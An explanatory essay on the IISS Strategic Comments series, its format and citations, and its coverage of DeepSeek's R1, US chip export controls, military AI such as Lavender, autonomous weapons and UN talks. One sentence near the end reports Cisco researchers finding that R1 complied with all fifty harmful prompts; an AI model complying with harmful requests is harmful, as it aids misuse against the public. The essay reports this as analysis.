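# Strategic Comments: the IISS series of short analyses and its coverage of military AI

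## What a Strategic Comment is

Strategic Comments is a series of short briefings on international security. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a think tank in London, has published it since 1995, and the academic publisher Taylor & Francis distributes it as a journal. Each briefing, called a Strategic Comment or simply a Comment, is three or four pages long, has no byline and covers one subject, such as a treaty, a commodity market or a country's politics. Artificial intelligence is one of many subjects in the series, and some Comments are devoted to it, including one on the Chinese company DeepSeek.

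The IISS was founded in 1958. It is a registered charity with offices in London, Washington, Manama, Singapore and Berlin, according to Routledge, a Taylor & Francis imprint that sells its books. Routledge's *Welcome to IISS* says the institute studies military power, armed conflict, and the political and economic developments that could lead to conflict. By its own account on the website of ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, the institute sells publications and databases and also takes government, corporate and private money.

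The IISS describes the Comments on the journal's page as "authoritative, fact-rich briefings on international security and politico-military issues". It lists their intended readers as policymakers, journalists, business executives and foreign-affairs analysts. It does not mention academics, though it includes them among the readers of its Adelphi books.

### Length, frequency and subjects

The series has one volume per calendar year. A German library record, AGGB-Katalog's *Strategic comments*, dates volume 1 to 1995. Taylor & Francis's *2019 Journals Price List* (2018) gives volume 25 for 2019, and a later Taylor & Francis list gives volume 30 for 2024, so 2026 is volume 32. The 2019 list also gives ten issues a year, and the Chinese journal index behind CQVIP's *Strategic Comments* page still gives the same number.

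Each issue contains several Comments. CQVIP lists four in the second issue of 2026, on pages i–iv, v–vii, viii–x and xi–xiv. At that rate, the series publishes about forty Comments a year. Three or four pages are enough to give the facts of a case and judge where it is heading, but leave little room for a survey of other research or a long table of data.

Researcher.Life and Editage, two services that profile journals for prospective authors, between them list ten Comments from early 2026:

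| Listed date | Subjects of the Comments |
|---|---|
| 2 January | The new US national-security and defence strategies; the global copper market |
| 7 February | The French nuclear deterrent; the High Seas Treaty; digital currencies in the global payments system; the Argentine economy under President Javier Milei |
| 16 March | The expiry of New START; Albania's position on NATO's south-eastern flank; AI infrastructure in the Gulf; governance in the United Kingdom |

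Some of these are traditional subjects for a defence institute. New START, the last arms-control agreement between the United States and Russia, capped the warheads each side could deploy and expired on 5 February 2026, according to RUSI's *New START Expiry* (2026). Others have little to do with armies. The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life in international waters, came into force on 17 January, according to LCNR's *Marine Biological Diversity of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2026), a briefing from an Oxford research centre. Copper, digital currencies and Argentina are economic subjects. Only the Comment on the Gulf has AI in its title. Ten titles from one quarter are a small sample, but they give a fair idea of how much the series covers besides AI.

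The dates in the table need some care. The Comment on the French deterrent is dated 7 February, but this text can't have been published then because it discusses a speech that President Emmanuel Macron gave on 2 March at the Île-Longue submarine base. CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* (2026) reports that he used the speech to announce France's first increase in warheads since 1992 and a doctrine of "forward deterrence".

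The most likely explanation is that Taylor & Francis takes issue dates from a fixed calendar. Ten issues spread evenly over a year fall 36 or 37 days apart, which matches the spacing of 2 January, 7 February and 16 March. Unrelated journals from the same publisher fit the same calendar. Ingenta Connect, a journal aggregator, lists the second 2026 issue of *Agroecology and Sustainable Food Systems* under 7 February, and the tenth 2025 issues of *Climate Policy* and *Biofouling* under 26 November, when the tenth date would fall.

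Indexes also seem to add Comments individually. A Researcher.Life list included the New START Comment, dated 16 March, but not the earlier Argentine one, dated 7 February. Editage has both.

A listed date therefore identifies the issue a Comment belongs to, and the latest event in the text is a better guide to when it was finished. The listed dates can't be used to measure how quickly the institute responds to events. Going by them, the New START Comment came 39 days after the treaty lapsed and the High Seas Comment 21 days after that treaty took effect, but either figure could be off by weeks.

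### Authorship, review and access

The IISS credits the series to its own research staff and to "extraordinary members of the broader strategic studies community", meaning outside specialists. It does not tell readers who wrote each Comment, and its journal page lists no editor. Readers therefore cannot look up a writer's earlier judgements or check whether the writer has a stake in the subject. But the institute publishes the text under its own name, which probably encourages caution, since an error embarrasses the whole institute.

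Strategic Comments shows no sign of outside peer review. The IISS mentions none on the journal page, and Taylor & Francis tends to advertise peer review where a journal has it. For another of its titles on foreign and defence policy, Taylor & Francis promises double-anonymous review by at least two independent referees. The publisher's page for the Armed Conflict Survey, a sister title from the IISS, does use the words "authoritative peer-reviewed research", but in a pitch to advertisers, which is weak evidence of how anyone checks a Comment. Researcher.Life invites scholars to upload manuscripts for Strategic Comments, but the invitation reads like a template and doesn't mean much. Most likely, colleagues and editors at the institute review drafts and no external referee sees them.

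Reading the series normally requires a subscription. In 2019, according to Taylor & Francis, a year's online access for an institution started at £275, or £303 with the back issues to volume 1. Online access to Survival, the institute's larger journal, cost £469. By then Strategic Comments was not offered in print. Taylor & Francis was not always the publisher, as the library record for *Strategic Comments* at BIISS, a Bangladeshi research institute, lists the IISS itself as publisher of volume 9 in 2003. Taylor & Francis also sells libraries old volumes in three packages, which contain two, ten and five volumes of the series. If the packages run consecutively from the start, they cover 1995 to 2011.

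### Other publications it resembles

The IISS also publishes many other works, and people who cite "the IISS" often don't say which one they mean. The distinction matters because some are arguments by individuals, some are reference data, and some are the institute's collective product.

The Adelphi books, which have named authors, are the furthest from a Comment in length. The IISS lists Bill Emmott's volume on deterrence and Taiwan at pages 6 to 189 of the 2024 series, and one by Francis Gavin on American grand strategy at a hundred pages. The IISS calls the series its principal contribution to original academic research on policy, and traces it to Alastair Buchan's *The Evolution of NATO* in 1961.

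Survival, which began in 1959, appears every two months and consists largely of signed essays. Its stated purpose is to challenge conventional wisdom, and it is advertised as offering views that are "often controversial". In the April–May 2026 issue, according to the bookseller Hugendubel, Nathan Orlando writes about the part human judgement has played in averting the use of nuclear weapons, and Anwar Mhajne argues that AI in combat could push moral judgement aside by making human biases look neutral. These positions are the writers' own. The institute is more likely to publish a forceful thesis about AI and war in Survival than in a Strategic Comment.

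The Military Balance is a yearly reference work on the armed forces and defence spending of the world's countries. The Armed Conflict Survey is a similar annual on wars, with figures on deaths and refugees. A third annual, Strategic Survey, reviewed world affairs and ran from 1966 to 2022, according to the publication dates the IISS gives.

Like Strategic Comments, Strategic Dossiers are institutional publications, but they are book-length. According to the IISS, a team of specialists writes each one on a single theme, using the institute's data and graphics, and a Research Board chooses the topics and oversees quality. A Dossier is intended to be the standard reference on its theme, while a Comment is only meant to bring a busy reader up to date.

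Online analysis is the easiest to mistake for the series. These articles on the institute's website are often short and topical like a Comment, but they carry an author's name. Routledge adds to the confusion by describing Strategic Comments as "an online analysis of topical issues in international affairs". Subject and length do not reliably distinguish the two, so the dependable test is whether the IISS or Taylor & Francis labels the piece a Strategic Comment.

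The Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA) in Tokyo also has a series called Strategic Comments. Its research fellows write most of the papers and sign them. The two series overlap in subject as well. *"Forward Deterrence" and the New Age of France's Nuclear Deterrence* (Albessard, 2026), the seventh JIIA paper of 2026, deals with the same Macron speech as the IISS Comment on France. Anyone searching for "Strategic Comments" and French nuclear weapons could easily cite the wrong institute.

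### Citations and endorsements

Strategic Comments ranks in the bottom quarter of political science and international relations journals on the SCImago Journal Rank, according to Researcher.Life. The ranking uses data from Scopus, a large database of scholarly journals that indexes the series, and gives more weight to citations from prominent journals.

Counts of individual citations differ widely. CQVIP lists 741 articles with 515 citations, or about seven citations for every ten articles. Researcher.Life's *Strategic Comments* page shows 34 citations for some 1,400 articles, using figures from Scite, a service that sorts citations by whether the citing author supports or disputes the work. Forty Comments a year since 1995 would come to roughly 1,250, so Scite's article total looks closer to the full run and CQVIP's looks partial. Neither citation count is very reliable as an exact number,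 but both are small.

Citation counts are also a poor measure of what a Comment is for. Officials who read one before a meeting and journalists who use one for background don't cite it. By the time an academic paper on arms control has passed review, a three-page briefing on the state of play is out of date, so the paper will cite the treaty or a longer study instead. Because Comments are unsigned, they also miss out on the citations that scholars give to their own earlier articles. The low figures do suggest that researchers rarely treat the series as a source of new arguments, which is consistent with its stated purpose.

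Taylor & Francis advises readers to judge an article on its merits and never by its journal's metrics. The publisher also counts views of a journal's articles. That count would better reflect the readership the IISS wants, but it would miss copies emailed around a ministry.

The journal page instead carries praise from Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, for the series' "timely and accurate analyses"; from Richard Haass of the Council on Foreign Relations, who calls it "crisp, relevant and informative"; and from Jim Hoagland of *The Washington Post*, who admires its brevity. The institute selected these quotations to sell subscriptions, and they are not recent. Kissinger died in 2023, and Haass, whom the page still calls the Council's president, gave up that post the same year. The quotations show that the series has had readers among the people it was meant for, but they are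 not evidence about the accuracy of any particular Comment.

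## The series on AI competition between states

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Within days American commentators were arguing over whether US policy on selling chips to China had failed. The IISS analysed the question that year in *DeepSeek's release of an open-weight frontier AI model*, by John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington.

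This analysis is less certain to belong to Strategic Comments than the ten Comments from early 2026. CSET calls it just "a report" from the IISS, with no series, volume or number, and credits it to the CSET researchers Bansemer and Miller, whereas Comments have no byline. Its argument is therefore better treated as Bansemer and Miller's own than as a settled view of the institute.

The policy in dispute dates from October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted sales to China of certain chips and of the equipment for making them. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell give the history in CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The administration wanted to keep China from buying the best chips and also from designing or making its own. It tightened the rules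 in October 2023 and December 2024, and US allies adopted similar ones. By the time Biden left office, according to EUISS's *Tech War 2.0* (2025), the blocked goods included advanced memory chips, lithography machines and design software as well as AI processors. (The EUISS is the European Union's security institute and is separate from the IISS.)

### Bansemer and Miller's argument

The argument has four steps:

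1. R1 performed nearly as well as the top closed US models, whose makers keep the trained parameters to themselves.
2. DeepSeek developed it at a much lower cost.
3. Export controls left DeepSeek short of computing power, which pushed it to use memory more efficiently and to train on synthetic data, meaning data that AI models generate.
4. The controls therefore gave Chinese firms a reason to look for "algorithmic workarounds", ways of getting the same result from fewer or weaker chips.

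In the passage that CSET quotes, Bansemer and Miller cautiously write that the constraints "likely catalysed some of these innovations" at DeepSeek. This doesn't imply that the controls failed, since a company can respond cleverly to a shortage and still be worse off than it would be without one.

### How good and how cheap R1 was

The claim about performance holds up well. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, an article for machine-learning practitioners, presents R1 as a rival to OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and Shivakumar and his co-authors say that R1 roughly matched the advanced models of four US companies. But OpenAI had previewed o1 in September 2024 and announced its successor before R1 came out. Catching up with a model about four months old is impressive, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek had matched the best work inside American labs.

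Yasir Atalan, in CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, counts three other Chinese labs that announced models around the same time as DeepSeek and claimed to match or beat o1 on important tests. Atalan thinks the Chinese government probably coordinated the releases, but cites only their timing as evidence.

The claim about cost is weaker. The widely reported figure of $5.6 million is for V3, the earlier model from which DeepSeek built R1. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek multiplied about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, so the figure is an estimate of what the final training would have cost on rented chips. Huw Roberts points out in *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, that hardware, labour and experiments made the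 full cost significantly higher. The figure also excludes the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

Roberts compares the $5.6 million with an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. That would make DeepSeek's model about fourteen times cheaper, but the first figure is the company's own and the second is an estimate of a competitor's costs. Benjamin Pajot of IFRI, a French research institute, also doubts DeepSeek's figures. His *A “DeepSeek Moment”?* (2025) calls the company's work a significant optimisation of existing technology and "less a revolution". R1 was probably cheap by American standards, but the available figures don't show by how much.

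US technology stocks lost $1 trillion in value in a single day, according to Roberts, and Atalan reports a 17% fall in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia on 27 January. Investors feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. Atalan expects demand to rise instead, citing Jevons' paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently.

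### Whether the controls caused the savings

One of DeepSeek's main savings comes from a design called mixture of experts, in which a model consists of many smaller networks and runs only a few of them for each piece of text. V3.1, a later DeepSeek model, has 685 billion parameters, which puts it among the largest models, but it costs less to run than many closed rivals because it uses only a fraction of them for each query (Fortune, 2025). RUSI's *DeepSeek’s Disruption* treats this efficiency as the company's key advantage and as a way around many of the US restrictions.

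There is decent evidence that the controls had some influence on DeepSeek's engineering. DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips to comply with the 2022 rules. A lab with such chips has an obvious reason to write software that moves less data between them. DeepSeek's founder also called access to chips the company's biggest challenge, according to Roberts.

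But firms that faced no controls were interested in the same methods. Roberts notes that Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques and had experimented with them. Google researchers described a mixture-of-experts language model in 2017, and the French start-up Mistral, which was free to buy Nvidia's best chips, released one in December 2023. Mistral also had far less money than OpenAI, which suggests that a small budget is enough to make a lab use less computing. Chinese developers had another reason to cut costs because they were in a domestic price war, the "hundred model war".

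The controls may also have come too late to explain much of what DeepSeek had achieved by January 2025. DeepSeek obtained its H800s before Washington restricted that chip in October 2023, and Roberts suggests that the rules may not have had time to take full effect.

Most likely DeepSeek would have looked for savings even without the controls, and the controls affected which ones it found and how hard it worked on them. Bansemer and Miller's "some" seems about right. Their conclusion that controls create an incentive for workarounds is hard to dispute, but we learn little from it about how strong that incentive is compared with the ordinary wish to save money.

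### What distillation may have contributed

DeepSeek may also have saved money by distilling its competitors' models. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. The technique is common, but OpenAI's terms of service restrict its use for building competing models.

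The evidence against DeepSeek in early 2025 was suggestive. The Soufan Center (2025), a security research group in New York, reports that Microsoft believes people from DeepSeek extracted substantial data in 2024 through OpenAI's paid interface for software developers. It adds that DeepSeek's V3 model occasionally referred to itself as ChatGPT. The Soufan Center calls this second clue inconclusive. It is weak because the web is full of text written by ChatGPT, and any model trained on recent web pages might do the same. Microsoft's claim is more serious, though Microsoft was also a major investor in OpenAI.

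This affects Bansemer and Miller's argument because synthetic data is one of their two examples of an optimisation. If DeepSeek generated the data with its own models, that is an efficiency gain of the kind they describe. If it used OpenAI's models, the data is a product of distillation, and OpenAI in effect paid part of the cost of developing R1. Bansemer and Miller don't specify in the quoted passage whose models produced the data.

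Distillation is also hard to prevent with export controls on chips. A developer needs access to the stronger model and enough computing power to train on its answers, but far less hardware than the stronger model's maker used. DeepSeek's own licence lets anyone distil R1 by training new models on its outputs.

### Two think tanks on whether the controls work

Roberts and Atalan both reject the comparison with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957, but draw different policy lessons.

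Roberts bases this argument on scaling laws, the observed pattern that AI models improve as developers increase their size, training data and computing power. If more computing power keeps producing better models, the country with more chips has a lasting advantage. More efficient methods don't remove that advantage, because DeepSeek published its models and American companies can apply the same methods on more hardware. China would then need a breakthrough in domestic chipmaking to compete on equal terms. Roberts concludes that China is unlikely to overtake the United States in advanced AI in the medium term "if the scaling paradigm holds". If it doesn't, Roberts thinks China could benefit from its broader research, which includes brain-inspired AI, or from putting cheap models to better use in its economy.

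Atalan gives more weight to what DeepSeek managed to do under the controls and concludes that the controls "cannot kill innovation". But the CSIS commentary also contains a good argument for keeping some of them. A model is trained once, but running it for millions of users takes chips every day, so a shortage could stop Chinese companies from selling AI services around the world even if their models are excellent. Atalan recommends replacing blanket restrictions with more targeted ones and enforcing them better.

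Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell are more pessimistic and call the controls "at best a short-term palliative", partly because of smuggling. Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make 2 million components for its AI processors. Singapore charged three men over the purchase of $390 million worth of servers containing banned Nvidia chips, which then went to Malaysia. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell expect controls to work better on chipmaking machines, which are heavy, few in number and hard to install. Smuggling also complicates Bansemer and Miller's account, since a Chinese lab that can buy banned chips has less need for algorithmic workarounds.

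They also argue that controls encourage China to build its own industry. China's share of the world memory-chip market rose from almost nothing to 5% in five years. Huawei, which lost access to US technology in 2019, was selling products with advanced chips again by 2024. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, also finds that Beijing is pursuing independence at every level of the technology, with semiconductors receiving the most state support. These are better evidence than the new transistor and carbon-nanotube chip from Peking University that Shivakumar and his co-authors also mention, because a laboratory device can be many years from mass production and may never reach it.

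Much of the disagreement is about what the controls are supposed to achieve. RUSI's *Deepseek* (2025) quotes Louise Marie Hurel, who writes that they have "only delayed, not stopped" Chinese innovation and sees this as a reason for Washington to reassess its strategy. But according to EUISS, Biden's national security adviser had asked for "as large a lead as possible", and by that standard a delay is a partial success. It is harder to judge whether the delay justifies the revenue that American and allied chip firms have lost, and none of these commentaries includes a calculation.

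### The argument in late 2026

Chinese developers have continued to advance quickly since R1. VentureBeat reports that a version of DeepSeek's V3.2 reached gold-medal level in four competitions, including the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and that the company again released its models under an open licence. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the strongest American closed models by some months.

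R1 came out about four months after the preview of o1, so the gap has neither closed nor grown very wide. Roberts's forecast that China wouldn't overtake the United States has held so far. The idea that the controls would hurt much more once they had time to work looks weaker, at least judging by the quality of the models. But a steady gap doesn't show what would have happened without controls, and Chinese labs might be level by now if they could buy any chip they wanted.

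If distillation accounts for most of Chinese labs' progress, Bansemer and Miller gave too much credit to engineering under pressure. Their explanation holds up better if distillation is only one factor. Heavy reliance on distillation would also mean that Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, because a developer that learns mainly from a stronger model will find it hard to overtake that model. In that case, closer control over who uses American models would be a better remedy than tighter limits on chips.

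### Competition for other countries

Open-weight release also lets Chinese companies compete for users outside both countries. Anyone can download and adapt such a model and run it on their own machines. EUISS notes in its discussion of R1 that this helps those with little capital or infrastructure. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, describes a varied group of Chinese open models that had spread widely around the world within a year of R1's release. It ranks openness alongside performance as a main consideration when people choose a model.

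Atalan criticised a Biden-era rule that would have made advanced chips harder to obtain in some 150 countries, and warned that those countries would either build up their own industries or move closer to China. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025. The Gulf monarchies, which the rule would have restricted, have since become major sites for new data centres, and American chip policy may have helped. One of the Comments from early 2026 is about AI infrastructure in the Gulf.

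## The series on military AI and autonomous weapons

Armed forces use AI for many routine jobs, such as predicting when an engine will need repair. The controversy is mainly about systems that help choose whom or what to attack. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues for asking whether a particular military system is acceptable, because "AI" covers systems with very different problems. The most important distinction for both law and diplomacy is between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems.

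An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. This wording comes from a 2012 Pentagon directive, and SIPRI's *Towards Multilateral Policy on AWS* (2025) uses a similar definition. A weapon can meet the Pentagon's definition without any AI. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, needs only fairly simple electronics to circle over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dive into it.

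A decision-support system analyses data and suggests options to a human, who decides. *Stop Saying “AI”* treats intelligence processing and target nomination as separate uses, each with its own difficulties. Intelligence-processing software might find every vehicle in a day's drone footage and leave analysts to work out which ones matter. Target-nomination software recommends what to strike, so a mistake can lead much more directly to an attack.

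### When a human approves targets in seconds

Israel's Lavender system is the best-known hard case. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in April 2024 that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants and was wrong about roughly one in ten. They said they often spent about 20 seconds reviewing a name, mostly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli army denies using AI to identify militants and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

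Lavender counts as decision support, since a human has to order each strike. But if the officers' account is right, the human added very little. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review all 37,000 in about five working weeks. An officer can do little to detect a wrong identification in 20 seconds, so most of the software's errors would go undetected. International humanitarian law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A 20-second approval is hard to reconcile with that duty unless somebody else has already verified the target.

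*Artificial intelligence at war*, published on The Strategist, an Australian defence institute's commentary site, contrasts Lavender with GIS Arta, a Ukrainian system for directing artillery. GIS Arta combines information into a single picture of the battlefield and leaves its users to decide what to attack. The article favours this design because users apply their own knowledge of the situation, whereas Lavender's output ended up driving Israeli strategy. The comparison is a little unfair, because a tank is much easier to recognise than a member of an armed group who lives among civilians. Someone using a system designed like GIS Arta would still have to make that harder judgement.

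The American and Israeli air campaign against Iran in 2026 raised the same problem on a larger scale. According to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, the United States had not carried out precision strikes at such a rate in its modern history, and its widespread use of AI seems to have made the pace possible. Planners can prepare targets long before a war, and a bigger staff can check more of them, so a high rate of strikes doesn't prove that approval was careless. Better evidence would be how long reviewers had, what they saw and how often they rejected a proposal, but armed forces rarely publish any of this.

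These cases show that the formal category does not reliably indicate how much a human decides. A ship's crew that switches on an automatic gun against incoming missiles chooses the place, time and type of target, even though the gun fires by itself. An officer who approves Lavender's suggestions one by one may exercise less judgement than that crew.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make a related argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026). They want lawmakers to ask how autonomous a weapon is, not just whether it is autonomous, and they separate this debate from the one about the safety of the most advanced AI models. Horowitz worked at the Pentagon when it revised its directive in 2023, and treating autonomy as a matter of degree is convenient for a government that doesn't want a ban. It is still more accurate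 than a yes-or-no definition, although any treaty would have to set a threshold.

### Strategic Comments on drones and military AI

*The Drones of War* (May 2009) is the only Strategic Comment on these subjects that can be identified with reasonable confidence. The series has published well over a thousand Comments, so there may be others, especially from after 2013, when states began to discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations. Finding only one is therefore very weak evidence of how much attention the institute has paid to the subject.

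*The Drones of War* is almost certainly a genuine Strategic Comment, though the attribution comes from Amanote, an outside index of research papers, and not from the IISS or Taylor & Francis. The article's DOI, its permanent identifier, begins with Taylor & Francis's prefix and continues with digits from the journal's serial number. Amanote also lists the author as "unknown", as expected for a series without bylines.

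Amanote's entry has no abstract, and the title alone isn't evidence of a position on human control, law or escalation. The date suggests the Comment was about drones controlled by people. In 2009 the main American armed drones were the Predator and the Reaper, which crews flew remotely and which fired only when a crew member decided to. Public argument was mostly about whether the CIA's strikes in Pakistan were legal and how many civilians they killed. The Pentagon didn't issue its directive on autonomy until three years later. It would therefore be a mistake to cite *The Drones of War* as the institute's view of autonomous weapons.

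### What longer IISS work adds

Most of the institute's work on autonomy appears outside the series. IISS's research paper *Armed Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles and the Challenges of Autonomy* (2021) followed a two-day seminar in June of that year. According to the paper, armed forces are increasingly embracing uninhabited aircraft and want more automation to reduce the human workload, while much of the public remains uneasy about a perceived lack of human control. It also reports lawyers' concerns about how such weapons fit within the law of armed conflict.

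The paper refers to weapons that are increasingly automated "and perhaps one day autonomous", but autonomous weapons arguably already existed. Harpy had met the Pentagon's definition for decades, and in March 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, though it didn't establish that the drones had killed anyone in that mode. The paper's phrase makes more sense if "autonomous" means having something closer to human judgement, but a ban based on that definition would cover no weapon that anyone has built.

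IISS's *UAVs, ISR, Deterrence and War*, a Strategic Dossier from March 2026, covers the data link in detail. Ukraine has put Starlink satellite terminals on heavy drones such as the Nemesis, so battery life, rather than radio line of sight, now limits their range. Russia has experimented with Starlink on fixed-wing drones, including at least one Shahed, but doesn't seem to have adopted it widely.

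These details bear on autonomy because a human can't approve an attack over a broken link. *Stop Saying "AI"* discusses "last mile targeting", in which software takes over the final approach, for example after a drone loses contact with its operator. If the software keeps following the tank the operator chose, a human has still selected the target. If it can pick a different tank, the drone is an autonomous weapon. Jamming increases the military need for both functions, and better links reduce it. A reader who knows only the definition of an autonomous weapon would miss this, and a Comment has little room to explain it.

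*Survival*, which publishes its authors' own views, contains the more ambitious arguments. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer discuss the claim that such weapons would save money and make war more humane, but they focus on what happens between two states that both have them. They expect autonomous weapons to spread easily, start an arms race and make crises more dangerous.

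The argument about crises depends on how fast autonomous weapons react. If two hostile fleets of autonomous drones are operating close to each other, each side could lose its drones by reacting late, so each has a reason to let its software respond immediately. Neither side can test its software against the other's, which is secret, and an accidental move could set off a series of attacks before any human has understood the first one. Altmann and Sauer compare this to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes. A stock exchange can suspend trading, but two armed forces in a crisis have no authority above them that can halt the attacks.

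However, commanders have good reasons not to field weapons they can't control. Navies have used automatic guns against missiles since around 1980 without starting a war. Unmanned aircraft may even make restraint easier. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

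I think these objections weaken the argument without defeating it.

Naval guns are defensive and rarely face one another, so their record is weak evidence of how two autonomous fleets would interact. The war in Ukraine has supported the prediction about spread, since both sides have fielded cheap drones with some automatic targeting. The war can't test the prediction about crises, because the two countries were already fighting.

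Anna Gielas, writing in the August–September 2025 issue of IISS's *Survival*, argues that the interfaces of AI systems must keep human operators actively engaged, so that they retain their discretion and are mentally ready to intervene. Experience with the Patriot air-defence system supports this. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people, and later reviews criticised crews' trust in the system's automatic identification.

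But engagement takes time and attention, which armed forces hope to save. The 2021 IISS paper lists a lower human workload among the aims of automation. An operator who has to think about every drone can't supervise fifty, and an enemy who accepts less human involvement may act faster. Gielas's proposal therefore has a military disadvantage, and it is most persuasive where a wrong attack would do more harm than a slow one.

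The articles by Nathan Orlando and Anwar Mhajne in the April–May 2026 issue also deal with human judgement. Orlando writes about averting nuclear war. The most famous case is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly dismissed a computer warning of American missiles as a false alarm. But every nuclear crisis so far has ended without nuclear war, so the record doesn't show how often human judgement would fail. It has failed in other settings, such as in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The crew mistook it for a descending attacker, although the ship's computer had correctly recorded that it was climbing.

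Mhajne is concerned that AI makes bias look neutral. If analysts have long treated young men in one district as suspects, software trained on their decisions may reproduce that bias as a numerical score. The analysts would be biased without the software too, and a score is in principle easier to audit than a hunch. But an audit needs reliable information about who was actually a militant, and that is often missing after a strike.

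### The international talks

According to SIPRI, three sets of talks have run concurrently since 2023. The oldest takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts there has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017. States told it to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so any participating state can block a result.

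The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote. In 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. In November 2025, 156 states supported a further resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, but the United States and Russia were among the five that voted against it. A treaty negotiated through the Assembly could avoid a veto in Geneva, but might leave out states with some of the most advanced weapons.

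The third set of talks is REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands began in 2023. The summits' declarations have no legal force, yet only about 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit in Spain endorsed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

Companies also have a growing role in these discussions. Diplomats need their technical knowledge, but the companies have products to sell. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) examines the risk that industry will shape the rules in its own interest, and suggests ways for states to limit that risk while still consulting companies.

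The summits cover military AI in general, including decision support, while the Geneva group covers autonomous weapons. A binding agreement from Geneva might therefore leave out a system like Lavender if a human approves each strike. Existing humanitarian law, including the duty to verify targets, would still apply to those strikes.

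## The institute's outlook, funding and independence

People who call a think tank slanted may mean that it favours certain subjects, that it takes certain ideas for granted, or that its funders influence its conclusions. Each charge needs its own evidence. The titles in a series show which subjects it covers, but identifying its assumptions requires reading the articles, and proof of a donor's influence would normally come from drafts, letters or contracts. An institute can also consistently favour certain subjects and assumptions without any donor asking it to.

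### Which AI subjects the series covers

A critic could say that Strategic Comments treats AI mainly as a matter of state power, military balance and supply chains, and contains little about loss of control over AI systems, harm to civilians, or how carefully developers test their models.

The few known titles are consistent with the charge. One is about AI infrastructure in the Gulf and another is about armed drones. Bansemer and Miller's analysis of DeepSeek, if it belongs to the series, is largely about export controls. None of the titles mentions AI safety or civilian victims.

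But this is a tiny sample. IISS's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the year ended 30 September 2024* (2024) lists six examples of 2024 subjects: Iraq's response to the war in Gaza, strains between the United States and Turkey, the coup in Niger, India's relationship with Russia, the Schengen Area in the Balkans, and Palestinian banks. Adding the ten titles from early 2026 makes sixteen Comments, one of them about AI. If one Comment in forty dealt with AI safety, a random sample of sixteen would still have roughly a two-in-three chance of including none. The titles are therefore very weak evidence that the series ignores safety.

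Some of them also count against the charge. The series has covered Palestinian banks and a treaty on marine life, so its editors don't think that security is only about armies. Outside the series, the institute has published the *Survival* articles by Gielas and Mhajne.

The institute could reply that a strategic-studies institute is meant to cover state power and military balance, and that readers can find work on AI safety elsewhere. This is a good reason to leave out much of the technical research on AI models. It is less convincing for civilian harm, which is central to any war, and for loss of control, since a military system that its operators can't stop is a security problem. Developers' safety practices have also been a subject of ordinary diplomacy since governments discussed them at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The institute's charitable objects cover "any major international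 security issues", including social ones, so they don't rule these subjects out.

### The assumptions behind the analysis

In their DeepSeek analysis, Bansemer and Miller ask how the company built R1 cheaply and what this means for American controls. This framing treats the relative position of the United States and China as what matters most about R1. Someone worried about misuse would have started with how easily R1 can be misused. In January 2025, Cisco researchers tried fifty harmful prompts on R1, and it complied with all of them. Because the model is open-weight, DeepSeek can't withdraw it from people who have downloaded it.

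Neither question is wrong, but a busy official may not notice that there was a choice.

A focus on states is unsurprising given the backgrounds of the people who oversee the institute. Lord Sedwill, a former British national security adviser, chairs the trustees, according to the Open Charities profile *THE INTERNATIONAL INSTITUTE FOR STRATEGIC STUDIES*. The other trustees include John Brennan, a former director of the CIA, and Florence Parly, a former French armed forces minister. A separate Advisory Council helps with the institute's intellectual direction. Its members have included the head of General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, which makes the Predator and Reaper drones, and the chairman of the Swedish arms maker Saab.

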